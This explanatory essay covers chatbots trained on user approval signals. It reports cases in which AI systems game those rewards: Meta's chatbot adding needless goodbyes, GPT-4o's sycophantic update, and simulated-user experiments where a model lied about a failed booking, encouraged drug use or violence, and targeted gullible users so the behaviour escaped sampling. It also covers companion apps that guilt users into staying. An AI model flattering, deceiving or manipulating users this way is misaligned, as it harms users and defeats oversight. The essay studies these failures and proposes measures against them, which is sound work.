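A chatbot writes each answer for the person who will judge it, whereas a feed ranks posts written by other people. Developers record those judgements as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and emoji reactions. They can also record whether users keep talking or come back the next day. Any of these signals can become a proxy reward. Users provide them for free and, unlike paid raters, know what they were trying to do when they asked. But they usually rate an answer before acting on it.

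### Training on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's chatbot on the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, with the share of hearts raised to 10%, to predict the chance that a response would receive a heart. They then trained a language model on a mixture of this prediction and scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on real users, with about a million prompts each.

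| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on paid annotators' comparisons, so it is a proxy too. The 28% gain is a rise from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. Most of the change was in tone, which became more cheerful.

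People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply to a greeting and sometimes several times in a row. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because a satisfying conversation leads to both the farewell and the heart, but adding a farewell doesn't make a conversation satisfying.

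Approval can also diverge from benefit in ways that better data wouldn't fix. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that people like to have their views confirmed, that harm may appear only after they have given a rating, and that they can't see everything a chatbot does. For example, a user told that a flight is booked will probably be pleased even if the booking failed.

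### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as exploiting evaluators' quirks to make answers look preferable instead of improving them, which makes it a form of reward gaming. A chatbot can flatter users even while contradicting them, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes that they think they did something wrong.

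The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

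Within days, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

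An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' clicks scores them 0.2 and 0.8. If clicks make up 10% of the combined score, the honest answer gets 0.92 and the flattering one 0.62. At 50%, the honest answer gets 0.60 and the flattering one 0.70. The flattering answer scores higher whenever the weight on clicks is above 40%, even if both signals are as accurate as before.

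OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. No test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because users had responded well.

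The trial wasn't an independent check on the training. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It had trained the model partly to get thumbs-up clicks, then took users' approval as evidence that the training had worked. Users' liking for agreement could raise both the reward and the trial results. The testers' unease was more useful because it came from a different source.

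OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed only the new reward. So the case is better evidence about the testing than about how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks.

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as grounds for stopping a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try models early, and announce even small updates. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily but did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

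### An earlier experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues ran their experiments before the GPT-4o update, on models that are now old, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The experiments are still useful because the researchers controlled who gave the feedback. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those rated well and fewer like those rated badly.

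Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. In another, modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded encouragement.

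The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. This selective behaviour is hard to detect by sampling, because someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user.

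Paid raters offer some protection here, because a chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will score its answer, though it can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. But users reveal a lot about themselves in the conversations they then rate.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- They mixed in standard safety training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.
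- They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter was best everywhere. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead began to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

The obvious weakness is that the users were simulated. The researchers decided what these users would reward and described the gameable ones as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, though they report that the result didn't depend on that wording. The experiments show what training can do if such users exist, but not how many real people are like them.

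### How common sycophancy is, and what it does

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 11,587 prompts. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post chosen, the community had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

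These rates count only responses that explicitly took a side. A typical model took a side on about 1,430 of the 6,560 statements about harmful acts, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of all 6,560. The headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, is also hard to interpret because the human rate for the forum posts was zero by design.

The same paper reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a quarrel where others had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of endorsing replies compared with critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

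| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's style (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, varying its stated source (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

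The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but all were in the same direction. Neither the reply's tone (warm or neutral) nor its stated source (a person or an AI) significantly affected people's judgements. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had read endorsing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the gap came from endorsement and how much from criticism. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right to stand firm. The researchers also measured people's intentions shortly after one session, not their later behaviour. The ratings are firmer evidence about training, because a developer who used them as a reward would push the chatbot towards endorsement.

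Data from real use show the same preference. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for those that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was more common than severe potential for the other two, but it occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three received thumbs-up more often than average.

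Such conversations became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, because the people who give feedback may have changed as well as the models.

### Companion chatbots that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. After a short conversation in which GPT-4o played the user, the researchers sent a farewell and recorded the reply, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation designed for wellbeing,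 used none of these tactics.

They then tested such replies on 1,161 people who had chatted with a bot for 15 minutes. After an ordinary goodbye from the bot, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the bot said there was one more thing it wanted to say before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained the effect of this reply. Across all the manipulative replies, anger explained some of the extra messages, as people argued with the bot, but enjoyment explained none of them. Among the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

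Manipulative farewells lengthen sessions without a matching benefit for users, as in the model from Kleinberg and colleagues. In a further experiment, they also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that measured only session length would miss the risk of losing users.

De Freitas and colleagues did not have access to the apps' training, so they can't show that optimising for engagement produced these replies. Designers may have written them into the bots' instructions, or the models may have imitated clingy characters in fiction. By contrast, a reward for hearts taught Meta's chatbot to end conversations too early. A reward for time spent would plausibly teach a chatbot to prolong them.

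Some large developers now say that time spent with their chatbots is not a goal. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about time or clicks, although it also looked at whether they returned. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to foster engagement or reliance that isn't in the user's interest. Outsiders can't compare these statements of intent with the weights used in training. Han and colleagues at Meta named retention, engagement and trust as signals that future training might use.

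### The case for listening to users

Approval often reflects usefulness. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Han and colleagues found that the heart and helpfulness objectives were generally positively correlated. They also compared people's first-day reactions with whether they were still active in the second week. After adjusting for the amount of first-day use, a ten-point rise in the percentage of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, the same rise in thumbs-up with 5% higher odds, and the same rise in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

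Another argument for training on user ratings is fairness. Paid annotators follow guidelines written by the developer, and their priorities may differ from users'. A developer that overrides users' ratings because it thinks they like the wrong things is imposing its own judgement. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings they found could partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others.

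These points support using approval as one signal among several. But the link between approval and retention is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may both leave more hearts and stay longer. Retention also doesn't show that users benefit, as Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that had made them less willing to apologise. Approval is most trustworthy when users can check the result themselves, for example by running code, and least trustworthy when they ask for advice because they are unsure of their own judgement. They then have to use that same judgement to rate the answer.

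### Measures that might do better

Asking users to rate a conversation a week later would give them time to see what happened. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence that this could work. Ratings were below average for conversations in which users appeared to have acted on the chatbot's judgements or sent messages it had written, and some of those users expressed regret. But ratings did not fall in the same way when users had adopted distorted beliefs. A chatbot could therefore get good delayed ratings by changing what users believe, which would be user tampering.

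Delayed ratings also depend on who replies. Suppose a chatbot helps 60 people, who would rate it 4 out of 5, and harms 40, who would rate it 1. The true average is 2.8. If half of the harmed users stop using the chatbot and don't reply, the measured average is 3.25, so driving away dissatisfied users improves the score.

Expert reviewers can notice problems that nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI's testers partly did. But expert review is expensive, and reviewers can read few conversations, so they could easily miss behaviour aimed at 2% of users. If reviewers' scores were used as a reward, a chatbot could learn to show the signs of independence they look for, such as objecting mildly before agreeing with the user anyway.

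Outcome checks compare what the chatbot claimed with what happened. In the booking experiment, checking the airline's records would have exposed the lie. But the records wouldn't have exposed the chatbot that talked people out of travelling, unless the developer also counted how many users had arrived wanting a ticket. Personal advice is harder to check because the right outcome is often unclear. Reconciling, for example, may be good for one couple and dangerous for another.

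Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release. Such tests need some cases where the user is right and some where the user is wrong, because a chatbot that told everyone they were at fault would get a perfect score on a test that used only the 2,000 forum posts.

Han and colleagues propose changing the reward so that predicted hearts count only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of always being added to it. A needless goodbye would then earn nothing if it made an answer unhelpful. The chatbot could still gain from answers that the helpfulness model wrongly scores highly. These might include confident falsehoods, since the model that predicts hearts is poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.
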